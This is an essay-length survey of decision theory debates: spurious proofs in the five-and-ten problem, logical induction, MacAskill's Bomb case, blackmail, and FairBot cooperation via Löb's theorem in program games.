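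Another repair is the chicken rule, which a commenter on *Issue with the 5-10 problem* describes as an instruction to take the $10 if the agent proves that it will take the $5. The agent would then make the proof's conclusion false, so a sound system can't contain such a proof. The rule also blocks the Löb argument. Even if P is provable, the agent might find a proof that it takes the $5 and respond by taking the $10. Roughly speaking, the system can't rule out that it contains such a proof, so it can no longer prove that if P is provable, then P is true.

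One could also hide the agent's source code from the part that searches for proofs. The search then can't use facts about which act the agent will choose, so taking the $10 remains an open possibility. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this restores a sharp boundary between the agent's decision process and everything else. This is a serious drawback for a theory like UDT, because an agent that can't reason about its own code can't prove that a predictor is running a copy of it.

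Demski and Garrabrant argue that making the agent less certain about its situation often doesn't work. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within that 95%. If it can imagine taking the $10 only through a hardware fault, it may expect the fault to have other bad consequences, as the EDT agent does in the cosmic ray problem.

Epsilon-exploration is more promising. The agent occasionally acts at random, at moments it can't predict, and learns from what happens. If it plays the game often enough, it will eventually take the $10 and discover that it gets $10.

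But a random act can have different results from doing the same thing as a policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that occurs only as a rare random experiment may go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly matters. The agent would learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable. If it then adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and refuse to hire it. Exploration shows what happens when an agent's act departs from its usual reasoning, but FDT requires the agent to know what would happen if the reasoning itself were different.

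### Betting on unproved statements

In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1. An agent who knows her own source code therefore knows what she will do, however hard it is to compute. Every other act then has probability 0, so she can't condition on it. To avoid this, she needs probabilities for mathematical statements that she hasn't yet proved or disproved.

*Logical Induction* (2016) provides a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Levine explains it as a market in those statements. Each day the method sets a price for every statement, while a process of deduction gradually reveals which ones are theorems. A share in "this distant digit of pi is even" pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price near 50 cents is reasonable before anyone has worked out the digit. The one requirement is that no trader who uses a reasonably fast algorithm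 and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

Logical induction weakens a traditional requirement for rational belief. According to a standard argument, an agent's probabilities are coherent only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against her, which is a set of bets that she would accept even though she is certain to lose money overall. Logical induction requires only that no fast algorithm can exploit her without limit, so a reasoner with limited time can meet the standard. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that the method uses resources inefficiently, that its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that it isn't a procedure for making decisions.

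An agent could try to use a logical inductor for decisions by conditioning on what her own function returns. While she is still deliberating, both outputs can have probabilities above zero. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem can reappear. Suppose a trader bets that the agent will get nothing if she takes the $10. If this persuades her to take the $5, the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round, so the market doesn't correct the false prediction about taking the $10.

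The post discusses epsilon-exploration as a fix and compares it to the chicken rule. The security guard's problem applies here too. A logical inductor can also learn too much for an agent that wants to act on a policy it would have chosen earlier.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the same payoffs, but replaces the coin with a digit of pi that you have never seen. It tells you that the digit is odd, which means you have lost, and asks for the $100.

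Let *q* be the probability your prior gives to the digit being even. As before, paying is the better policy if *q* is above 1/101. With a coin, you can set *q* by imagining the moment before the toss, but the digit of pi never had a chance of being different, so *q* depends entirely on how much mathematics you allow into the prior.

| What the prior takes into account | Probability that the digit is even | Value of a policy of paying |
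|---|---|---|
| No calculation of the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| An odd result from a calculator that is right 99.5% of the time | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| A proof that the digit is odd | 0 | −$100 |

An agent who leaves out every calculation would pay, and one who includes the proof would refuse. Under UDT, she chooses the best policy by her prior, but the theory doesn't specify which row to use. Logical updatelessness is researchers' term for the ability to ignore mathematical discoveries in this way.

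She can't solve the problem by ignoring as much mathematics as possible. She needs some arithmetic to calculate that the policy is worth $4,950, and enough knowledge of programs to recognise that Omega is predicting her. If she goes back to a time before she knew these things, her prior is too uninformed for her to choose a good policy, but by the time she can reason well, she may already have computed the digit. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise, whereas a real agent has to keep thinking of new possibilities.

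The digit of pi also introduces a second counterpossible. Besides supposing that her function returns something else, the agent has to suppose that pi has a different digit. Any other program that uses the digit might then behave differently too, and she has to decide which of these changes to include.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that chose its policy while uncertain which logical theory was true of its world. The post concludes that this is the wrong kind of uncertainty. The mugging requires the agent to be unsure what a particular computation will return, which is different from being unsure which axioms hold.

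*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases from "mixed-upside" ones. Roughly, in an all-upside case the agent gains by following the policy without sacrificing one branch for another, while in a mixed-upside case she accepts a loss in one branch to gain in another. The mugging is mixed-upside. The post suggests that one method might handle all-upside cases with strong general guarantees, but that mixed-upside cases will need compromises and a method with weaker guarantees.

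More recent work treats updatelessness as a matter of degree. An agent can respond to some kinds of information and not others, whether the information comes from a coin flip or a computation. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 LessWrong post, drew the objection that an updateless agent needn't avoid learning anything. The reply was that the post's arguments already assumed this, and that the agent's task is "ex ante deciding whether to let this action depend on this information". In the mugging, the agent may compute any number of digits of pi if it has already decided whether the result may affect its answer to Omega. But deciding this well requires some reasoning first, and there is still no agreed rule for how much of that reasoning the agent's policy should take into account.

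## Accepting a known loss for the sake of a policy

In the counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows FDT or UDT gives up $100. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, in which the same reasoning leads the agent to her death.

### Bomb

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it.

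A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which of two boxes, Left or Right, she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and left that box empty if it predicted Left. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and no predictor will forecast her choices again.

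CDT and EDT both tell her to pay the $100. To find FDT's answer, let *B* be how bad burning to death is for her, measured in dollars. If her decision function returns "Left" when she reads the note, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left the box empty. By her prior, the two outputs have these expected costs:

- Left: 10^−24 × *B*
- Right: $100

Left is cheaper unless *B* is more than $10^26. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of burning to death to save $100 has a *B* of no more than $100 billion, far below that threshold. Under FDT, such a person should therefore take the box with the bomb.

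One commenter on MacAskill's critique thinks the case relies on a bias about tiny risks of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse $100 to press a button that had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor wrong 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. This version is less frightening, but under FDT, an agent who can see the fine should still take Left and pay $1,000 when she could take Right and pay $100.

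### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice in Bomb violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what utility each act would bring, she should choose the act with the highest utility. In such a case she doesn't need to calculate expected utility.

Suppose the agent is certain that the bomb is in Left. Only one state is then possible, and in it she loses *B* if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right, so the principle requires her to take Right. But under FDT, she uses the note only to identify which output she is choosing, namely what to do on reading such a note. She then compares 10^−24 × *B* with $100, as if she didn't know where the bomb was, and prefers Left even though she knows it will turn out worse.

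One could object that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that one could state a similar principle for near certainty. If burning is as bad as losing $1 billion, an agent who conditions on what she sees should take Right unless she thinks the chance of a bomb is below one in ten million.

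Several commenters reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out choices that many people approve of. Parfit's hitchhiker knows she is safe when she reaches the city, so under the principle she should keep the $1,000. Another example is refusing to answer questions about a crime. An innocent person may do better by saying she is innocent. But if she stays silent only when she is guilty, her silence reveals her guilt, so a policy of silence protects her only if she also follows it when she is innocent.

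These examples are less clear than Bomb because honesty, gratitude and reputation may influence our judgments of them. The agent in Bomb has made no promise and will never meet anyone again. A causal decision theorist can also accept what the principle implies about a purely selfish hitchhiker, as many already do.

### Judging the choice from the start of the game

Demski accepts FDT's advice because he judges agents from a point before the prediction was made. Agents who would take Left almost always find it empty and save $100. In the comments on the critique, he compares objecting to the one case where Left isn't empty with calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because it lost. Another commenter compares it to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

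The gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, but the agent in Bomb chooses afterwards. She is more like a passenger on a falling plane who can buy a parachute for $100. That passenger should buy the parachute, even though boarding the plane was reasonable. A defender of FDT can answer that being willing to buy a parachute doesn't make planes crash, while being willing to take Right is why the predictor puts a bomb in Left. As with the transparent boxes, this answer defends the policy of taking Left but not the act of taking it once the agent knows the bomb is there.

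Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of game trees, which show every point at which a player might have to choose. Choosing the strategy with the best average result from the start of the game means taking Left in Bomb. Requiring the best choice at every point, given that the player has reached it, means taking Right. If there were no predictor and Left simply burned the agent while Right cost $100, FDT would recommend Right too.

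Schwarz uses the opposite standard. In a reply to a comment on his post, he suggests asking which theory gives better results across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents by this measure. He admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) adds a case in which the loss is common. Everyone in the world is asleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to see whether you would painfully cut off your leg thirty years after waking up, and it wakes you only if it predicts that you would. Thirty years have now passed, and you must decide whether to cut off your leg.

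If being awake is worth *W* and keeping the leg is worth *L*, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × *W*. Cutting is the better policy if being awake is worth even slightly more than the leg. Nearly everyone who follows this policy wakes up and eventually loses a leg, so a defender of FDT can't dismiss the loss as a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident. But these agents also get decades of life from the policy, as the hitchhiker does, while the agent who burns in Bomb gets nothing. Anyone who thinks the selfish hitchhiker should pay but this agent shouldn't cut needs to explain how losing a leg differs from losing $1,000, other than being a greater loss.

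### What the simulation sees

Dai pointed out in the comments on MacAskill's critique that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees in Left. She might see a bomb or an empty box, and this changes which policy is best. Leaving out the pointless policy of paying only when Left is empty, the average costs are:

| Policy | Simulation sees a bomb | Simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
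| Always take Left | 10^−24 × *B* | 10^−24 × *B* |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb | Just under $100 | 10^−24 × $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the third policy is best. The predictor sees the simulation take Left and almost always leaves the box empty. On the rare occasions when the agent finds a bomb, she can pay $100 to take Right without having made the bomb more likely. UDT then recommends taking Right, as CDT and EDT do, and it recommends burning only if the simulation sees a bomb.

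The note causes a related problem, which commenters discuss under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT. If the predictor always left a note truthfully stating its prediction, an agent could read it and do the opposite. The predictor would then always be wrong about her, which contradicts its error rate.

One can repair the case by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts the bomb in Left if it predicts that she would take Right on seeing it there. This removes the ambiguity and the contradiction, and FDT still recommends Left.

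### Whether the agent might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that an FDT agent takes Left knowing that she will burn. The simulated agent sees the same bomb, so neither can tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the box empty, and nobody burns.

The post illustrates this with a game called Identical Rooms. Omega puts you to sleep in one of two identical rooms, depending on a coin toss, and gives you a pill that makes you forget what happened. You may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box has an expected value of $4,950. You can't tell how the coin landed, so it is no use asking whether to take the box if it landed tails. The post argues that asking what to do if the bomb is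 really there is the same mistake.

The probability that an agent who sees a bomb is the simulation depends on her policy. Suppose we count the simulated agent and the real one equally. If her policy is to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so if she sees one, she should be nearly certain that she is the simulation. If her policy is to take Right, both of them see a bomb, and she should be about 50% confident that she is the simulation. The argument is therefore much more reassuring to someone who has already settled on Left.

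Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers. The first is to suppose that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows from being conscious that she is real. *Critiques of FDT* argues that this knowledge would affect her decision, so the simulation would no longer match her. But an unconscious model of someone who reasons "I am conscious, so I am real" might go through the same steps and return the same output. Decision theory doesn't settle whether the real agent can trust that reasoning, which is a question about consciousness.

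The second answer is that a selfish simulation wouldn't care what happened to the person outside. Dai had made a similar point in 2019. Suppose the agent cares only about whichever person she is. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't give this answer, because its utility function doesn't single out one person as "me".

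Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said that she could still defend taking Right because she had not bound herself. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that something was wrong with her values. He thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for designing AI systems, which don't need them.

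All this depends on the predictor simulating the agent. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* suggests that the predictor could have carefully analysed the agent's brain instead. The agent would then have no reason to think she might be a simulation, but FDT would still recommend Left, because the prediction would still depend on what her decision function returns. FDT therefore doesn't rely on her doubt about whether she is a simulation, though that doubt may make the advice easier to accept.

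She might also doubt the story about the predictor. Suppose she assigned a prior probability of one in a million to the predictor being a fraud who would plant the bomb whatever she would do. A policy of taking Left would then have an expected loss of about *B* / 1,000,000, and FDT would recommend Right if burning was worse than losing $100 million. A real person who found such a note should probably take Right on any of these theories.

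Suppose the agent is real, she knows where the bomb is, and her prior ruled out fraud. Taking Left will kill her and help nobody. The only remaining argument for taking it is that doing so was part of the best policy according to her prior. Demski's reply still applies here, but he must accept that she should take Left and burn to death.

### A father who followed FDT

In Bomb, the predictor studied the agent herself, but there is no predictor in Schwarz's Procreation, where a man decides whether to have children. FDT's advice to the man comes from supposing a different output for everyone who follows FDT in the same situation, including his father.

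Let *m* be the value of a miserable life, *g* the value of a good one, and 0 the value of never existing. Let *r* be the man's probability that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT's output is "have children", the man exists and is miserable, which is worth *m*. If it is "don't", he exists only if his father did not follow FDT or faced a different choice, so the expected value is (1 − *r*) × *g*. With *m* at 40 and *g* at 100, under FDT he should have children if *r* is above 60%. He knows that he exists but leaves this out of the calculation, just as the agent in Bomb leaves out the bomb.

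One commenter argues that no FDT agent could ever be in this situation. The father would have had children only because his own existence depended on his father making the same choice, and so on back through the generations. But some ancestor must have lacked this reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of his descendants would exist. Another commenter says the father's and son's choices can't have been the same, because the father's existence didn't depend on the son's choice in the way the son's depends on the father's.

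Schwarz replies that he didn't say the father definitely faced the same choice, only that the son has "reason to believe" he did. This seems to answer the objection, since the first man in the line could have had children because of misleading evidence about his own father, and his son's evidence could then be correct. Schwarz adds that CDT and EDT can both handle the case without paradox, and that he would change his mind if someone worked through FDT's calculation and reached a different result.

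A third commenter objects that the comparison is unfair, because a CDT agent can choose a good life while an FDT agent has to choose between misery and not existing. But both agents could have the same father, who followed FDT and had a son. If that son follows CDT, he can remain childless and have a good life. The FDT agent has worse options only if his father's choice counts as part of his own.

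A simpler example came out of the same discussion. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She tells him, truthfully, that she had read the FDT paper, worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and was so amused that she paid him $20 instead of $10. Fred would end up with $11 if FDT's output were "return it" and $10 if it were "keep it", so if he follows FDT, he gives her the $9.

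Alice responded to what FDT recommends, so she doesn't need to know which theory Fred follows. A Fred who follows CDT also gets $20, and he keeps all of it. FDT agents therefore do worse here even on average, counting from before Alice decides how much to pay. A defender could call the game unfair because it is built around one theory's output, but Alice has no interest in punishing FDT agents, and Fred's payoff depends on his act, not on how he chose it. This game, like the one that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona, is hard to rule out without a definition of fairness. FDT's defenders could also say that Fred's own decision function matters, not FDT in general, but they would then have to explain when a stranger who follows FDT shares that function.

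### Right dispositions and wrong acts

MacAskill thinks one can keep what is attractive about FDT without accepting its advice in cases like Bomb, by assessing acts and characters separately. On the view he calls global expected utility theory, the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same test applies separately to characters, motives, dispositions and sets of rules. He prefers a causal version, Global CDT.

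Global CDT may imply that a selfish agent in a prisoner's dilemma should defect but should also be someone who cooperates, because being cooperative can cause other people to trust her, offer her more opportunities and treat her better in later games. MacAskill doesn't think this is a contradiction, since the act of cooperating is irrational but the disposition that produces it is rational. Likewise, in Bomb, it would have been good if the agent had been disposed to take Left when the predictor studied her, but taking Left now is still wrong.

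He contrasts this with rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the best rules. FDT seems to judge acts similarly. On Global CDT, an act isn't right just because it comes from a good disposition.

Demski replies that outputs can be evaluated too. He thinks Global CDT and its evidential counterpart both favour "Left" as the output of an agent's algorithm in Bomb, since this output is good for the agent whenever a predictor runs the same algorithm. Distinguishing acts from outputs doesn't tell the agent which evaluation to follow, and she can take only one box. MacAskill can answer that she is asking what to do, so the evaluation of acts is the relevant one. But then he has to accept that the correct theory of action may recommend acts that the best kind of agent wouldn't perform.

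As with precommitments, the value of being disposed to take Left depends on when the agent acquires the disposition. If she first thinks about such problems when she is standing in front of the bomb, becoming someone who takes Left can only hurt her. Global CDT then recommends neither taking Left nor becoming disposed to take it, while FDT still recommends taking Left.

### The dispute in 2026

Bentham's Bulldog makes much the same distinction between dispositions that benefit an agent and acts that are rational, and accuses FDT's defenders of assuming there is no difference. The essay also repeats MacAskill's objection that FDT doesn't give definite advice, and argues that correlations can't determine how a predictor's algorithm depends on the agent's.

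The essay considers a rule that FDT should count only correlations between algorithms, which would exclude an ordinary lesion. But suppose an algorithm checks whether people have a lesion, then damages the health of those who do and makes them more likely to smoke. The correlation is now between two algorithms. If FDT counted this correlation, it would recommend not smoking, even though smoking still does no harm. This is a good objection to the rule, though Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an assumed graph instead.

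*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, leaves that objection to specialists and defends FDT's record. It discusses Newcomb's Revenge, a game in which a being named Omicron pays $1,000,000 to anyone it predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone can also take $1,000, so CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000.

The reply argues that FDT agents lose only if Omicron deceives the simulated agent into thinking she is playing the ordinary game. An FDT agent who knew how the two games were connected would two-box in both and get $1,001,000. If deception is allowed, one can also invent Newcomb's Apology, which reverses the payoffs to reward one-boxing. If the two games are given equal weight, they cancel out, leaving only the fair problems as a basis for choosing between the theories.

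Newcomb's problem can't be cancelled in the same way by a predictor that openly fills the box for two-boxers, because FDT agents would then two-box too and tie with CDT agents. The symmetry argument is therefore a reasonable answer to games that depend on deception. It doesn't help with Bomb, in which the predictor responds only to what the agent would do and the note is true. FDT agents do better there on average, but critics object to what happens to the agent who sees the bomb. As a commenter on the reply points out, "better outcomes" could mean the outcomes of a single decision or of adopting an algorithm.

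The July 2026 essay that recasts FDT as a theory of commitment proposes a way to settle the dispute. An agent makes one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. This commitment covers Bomb even if she never foresaw it. Facing the bomb, she takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that it is irrational as a single act. The essay treats it as an empirical question whether a real person could do this.

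This reading keeps FDT's advice but gives up the claim that following it is rational at the time, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares set out to defend. Its defenders also need to explain why a past commitment should still bind the agent. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that people generally can't bind themselves by deciding. Someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to choose then, and can treat the resolution as advice from an earlier self. If the agent in Bomb can do the same, she has no reason to choose to burn, and if she can't, she no longer has a choice for a decision theory to guide.

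A CDT agent would also leave Bomb out of her commitment, just as she wouldn't rewrite herself to pay an Omega that had already scanned her.

*Decision theory and metaphysics*, a later series of posts, treats commitment as only a starting point. It argues that the full theory makes sense only given certain metaphysical claims, and that these claims are true. Some metaphysical claims could change what is at stake in Bomb. The only people who gain from an agent's willingness to burn are versions of her for whom the predictor was right, and nothing in MacAskill's story suggests that these versions exist.

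## Threats, bargains and agents who predict each other

The predictor in Bomb gains nothing from what the agent chooses. A blackmailer also makes predictions, but he wants money and would rather not threaten people he expects to refuse. This makes FDT's advice easier to sympathise with, since most people can see why it's useful to be someone who doesn't give in to threats. It also creates a new difficulty, because a blackmailer can choose a policy too.

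### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that incriminates both himself and the agent. Publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. He has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running, and he starts it only if he predicts that she would pay in response to the demand. The demand has now arrived, and she must decide whether to pay.

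The blackmailer gains $1,000 if she pays and loses $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so starting the program is worthwhile only if he is more than about 99.9% sure that she will pay.

CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. (A CDT agent refuses in XOR blackmail because paying can't remove termites, but here paying does prevent the publication.) An FDT agent refuses, for the same reason that she leaves the $1,000 in the transparent boxes. The blackmailer foresees how she would respond to the demand, so she loses $1,000 if her function returns "pay", but he almost certainly never starts the program if it returns "refuse".

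Suppose he sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that he wrongly expects someone who would refuse to pay. If he always blackmails people who would pay, the average costs of the two policies are:

- Pay: $1,000
- Refuse: *e* × $1,000,000

Paying and refusing cost the same on average when the error rate *e* is 0.1%, so an FDT agent refuses below that rate and pays above it. Refusing costs $900 on average at 0.09% and $1,100 at 0.11%. Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% instead of 0.11%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 and an FDT agent would still refuse.

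The threshold is the size of the demand divided by the size of the damage. An FDT agent therefore gives in to some threats, especially small demands from people who are bad at judging whom to threaten. The threshold is lower if the blackmailer overlooks some of the people who would pay. If he misses half of them, a policy of paying costs $500 on average, and the agent should pay once *e* is above 0.05%.

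At an error rate of 0.09%, an agent who has received the demand and is going to refuse can infer that the blackmailer wrongly predicted she would pay. Under FDT she still refuses, and loses $1,000,000.

### Someone who has already received the demand

Schwarz thinks this advice is insane. In his version, the blackmailer wants $1 to keep a ruinous secret, and the agent is certain she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since she has already received the demand.

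One commenter replies that an infallible blackmailer would never threaten anyone who follows FDT. Receiving the demand would prove that the agent wasn't going to follow FDT, so the case in which she follows it and is ruined could never occur. Schwarz avoids this objection by stipulating that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible.

If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would pay a $1 demand unless the blackmailer wrongly threatened fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. So Schwarz and FDT's defenders disagree only about blackmailers who are almost never wrong about such people, but in those cases they disagree completely about what someone holding the letter should do.

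Another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, is that the person considering the demand may be a hypothetical version of the agent in the blackmailer's prediction, and that her decision settles whether she is real. She almost certainly is if she pays, and probably isn't if she refuses. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He understands the idea but finds no argument that it matters to rational choice. He admits he can't prove from neutral premises that paying is right, and thinks FDT's defenders can't prove the opposite.

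Schwarz accepts that agents who refuse have an advantage, and that creatures who often faced threats might have evolved to refuse them. He suggests that they could have evolved different desires instead of a different way of deciding. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald, and both will suffer if the secret comes out. If Donald is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than submit, refusing is his best act under CDT, and Stormy, knowing this, leaves him alone.

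As with the psychological twins, this changes the agent's preferences. Caring about others made the twins cooperate, but it doesn't help against a blackmailer. In mechanical blackmail, publication also hurts the blackmailer, so an agent who cared about him would have another reason to pay. To refuse, she would need enough pride or vengefulness that submitting felt as bad as losing another $999,000. If she relied on spite alone, she would have to value each dollar the blackmailer lost at more than 99.8 cents of her own.

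Such an agent would be as safe from a good predictor as an FDT agent, and she would never have to suppose that her function returned something else. However, her pride makes her refuse no matter how accurate the blackmailer is. When his error rate is 1%, refusing costs her $10,000 on average, while an FDT agent pays and loses $1,000. Vengefulness is therefore a cruder defence than choosing a policy. But a vengeful agent has a reason to refuse even after the demand arrives, which Schwarz thinks FDT fails to provide.

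### Programs that read each other

A blackmailer has to guess what the agent will do. Computer programs could in principle predict each other more accurately by reading each other's code. Game theorists have studied programs that do this, and some of their results resemble FDT's.

They usually begin with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs to the row player are:

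| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then plays. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, explains program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in the larger game of choosing a program.

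Mutual cooperation is possible in this larger game if both players use a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) credits this program to McAfee, and Levine calls it CliqueBot. Two players who use CliqueBot get 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most 1.

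CliqueBot recognises only exact copies of itself. If one player adds a comment to the code, both programs defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the code runs. A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot is a program of this kind. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

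As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs, there is no proof that a defector cooperates, so FairBot can't lose out to one. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since that is easy to prove. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. If each ran the other's code to find out, neither would finish.

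*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop and counts Yudkowsky as a co-author, showed that two FairBots cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which can also lead an agent to take $5 instead of $10. According to the theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can prove S.

Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument has five steps:

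1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Each FairBot searches through all possible proofs, so each will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot then cooperates, which makes P true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on how the programs work. Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
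5. So the proof that step 1 merely supposed does exist. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Neither program has to run the other or wait for it to finish. Each finds a finite proof about them both.

The same argument doesn't show that they both defect. FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, and a proof that both programs defect rules out a proof of cooperation only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the matching version of step 3 can't be proved within it.

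*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the same proof and checks that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If one player switched to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot would defect too, and that player would get 1 instead of 2.

A FairBot that searches every possible proof might never stop, so Critch considered a version that only searches proofs up to a certain length. Two copies of this version still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it has to be in practice is an open question. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked cooperation proofs of this kind by computer.

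Programs can also cooperate through simulation if they sometimes act without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may contain another, but after about 100 levels on average, one program cooperates without simulating. Each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. A drawback is that the program also cooperates with a defector 1% of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have worked out which equilibria such programs can reach. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than relying on Löb's theorem.

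### Cooperation without FDT

Two FairBots cooperate for a different reason than the psychological twins do. The twins cooperate under FDT because one function determines both of their acts, although neither can observe the other. FairBots can observe each other, and they can be written in different languages by people with different ideas about rationality. Each follows a fixed rule that makes cooperation depend on a proof, rather than deliberating about what to do.

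The people who submit the programs don't need FDT. A player's choice of program causally affects whether the other program cooperates, because the other program reads its code. A CDT agent who expects her opponent to submit FairBot can therefore submit FairBot too, since this gets her 2 and a program that defects would get her at most 1. She doesn't need to believe her choice is correlated with her opponent's.

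FDT is still relevant if the agent is herself the program and can reconsider after her opponent has read her code. A CDT agent would then defect, because her move can no longer causally affect her opponent's. An FDT agent would cooperate if her opponent had correctly worked out what her function returns. Program equilibrium explains why someone would want a cooperative program to represent them, but not why an agent who can reconsider should still cooperate.

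MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) includes a correspondent's suggestion that ordinary game theory could handle these problems if people specified them fully. On this view, people go wrong in how they formalise problems that contain good predictors, not in their decision theories, and FDT shows them how to formalise such problems. This is plausible when the choice is between programs or policies, as the FairBot results illustrate. But treating an agent who already has the letter in her hand as choosing a policy, and not just whether to pay, assumes most of what Schwarz disputes.

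A pragmatic variant of FDT from July 2026 builds on the connection with game theory. It sets aside the question of when two algorithms are really the same, and asks whether the agent can establish a useful match between her own decisions and something else in the world. She decides as follows:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it.
2. She looks for processes that match her own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled.
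3. For each likely match, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed suit, allowing for the chance that it wouldn't.
4. If the best of these policies beats CDT's recommendation, she follows it. Otherwise she does what CDT says.

She can look for matches by comparing code, by testing how another system responds to many inputs, or by checking a predictor's record in randomised trials. She ignores any match she can't find or exploit, such as the one MacAskill imagined between FDT's algorithm and the US economy. This makes FDT more usable, but the right choice then depends on what an agent can discover. Someone who can't tell whether the blackmailer has an accurate model of her would fall back on CDT and pay.

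The same proposal treats predictors as players in a game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a division of money, and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. People often reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A predictor who asks what the agent *would* do in some situation is like the proposer. Bomb then resembles an attack by criminals who encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but prefer to attack only companies that will pay. A policy of refusing protects a company from most attacks, but does it great harm if the criminals wrongly expect it to pay.

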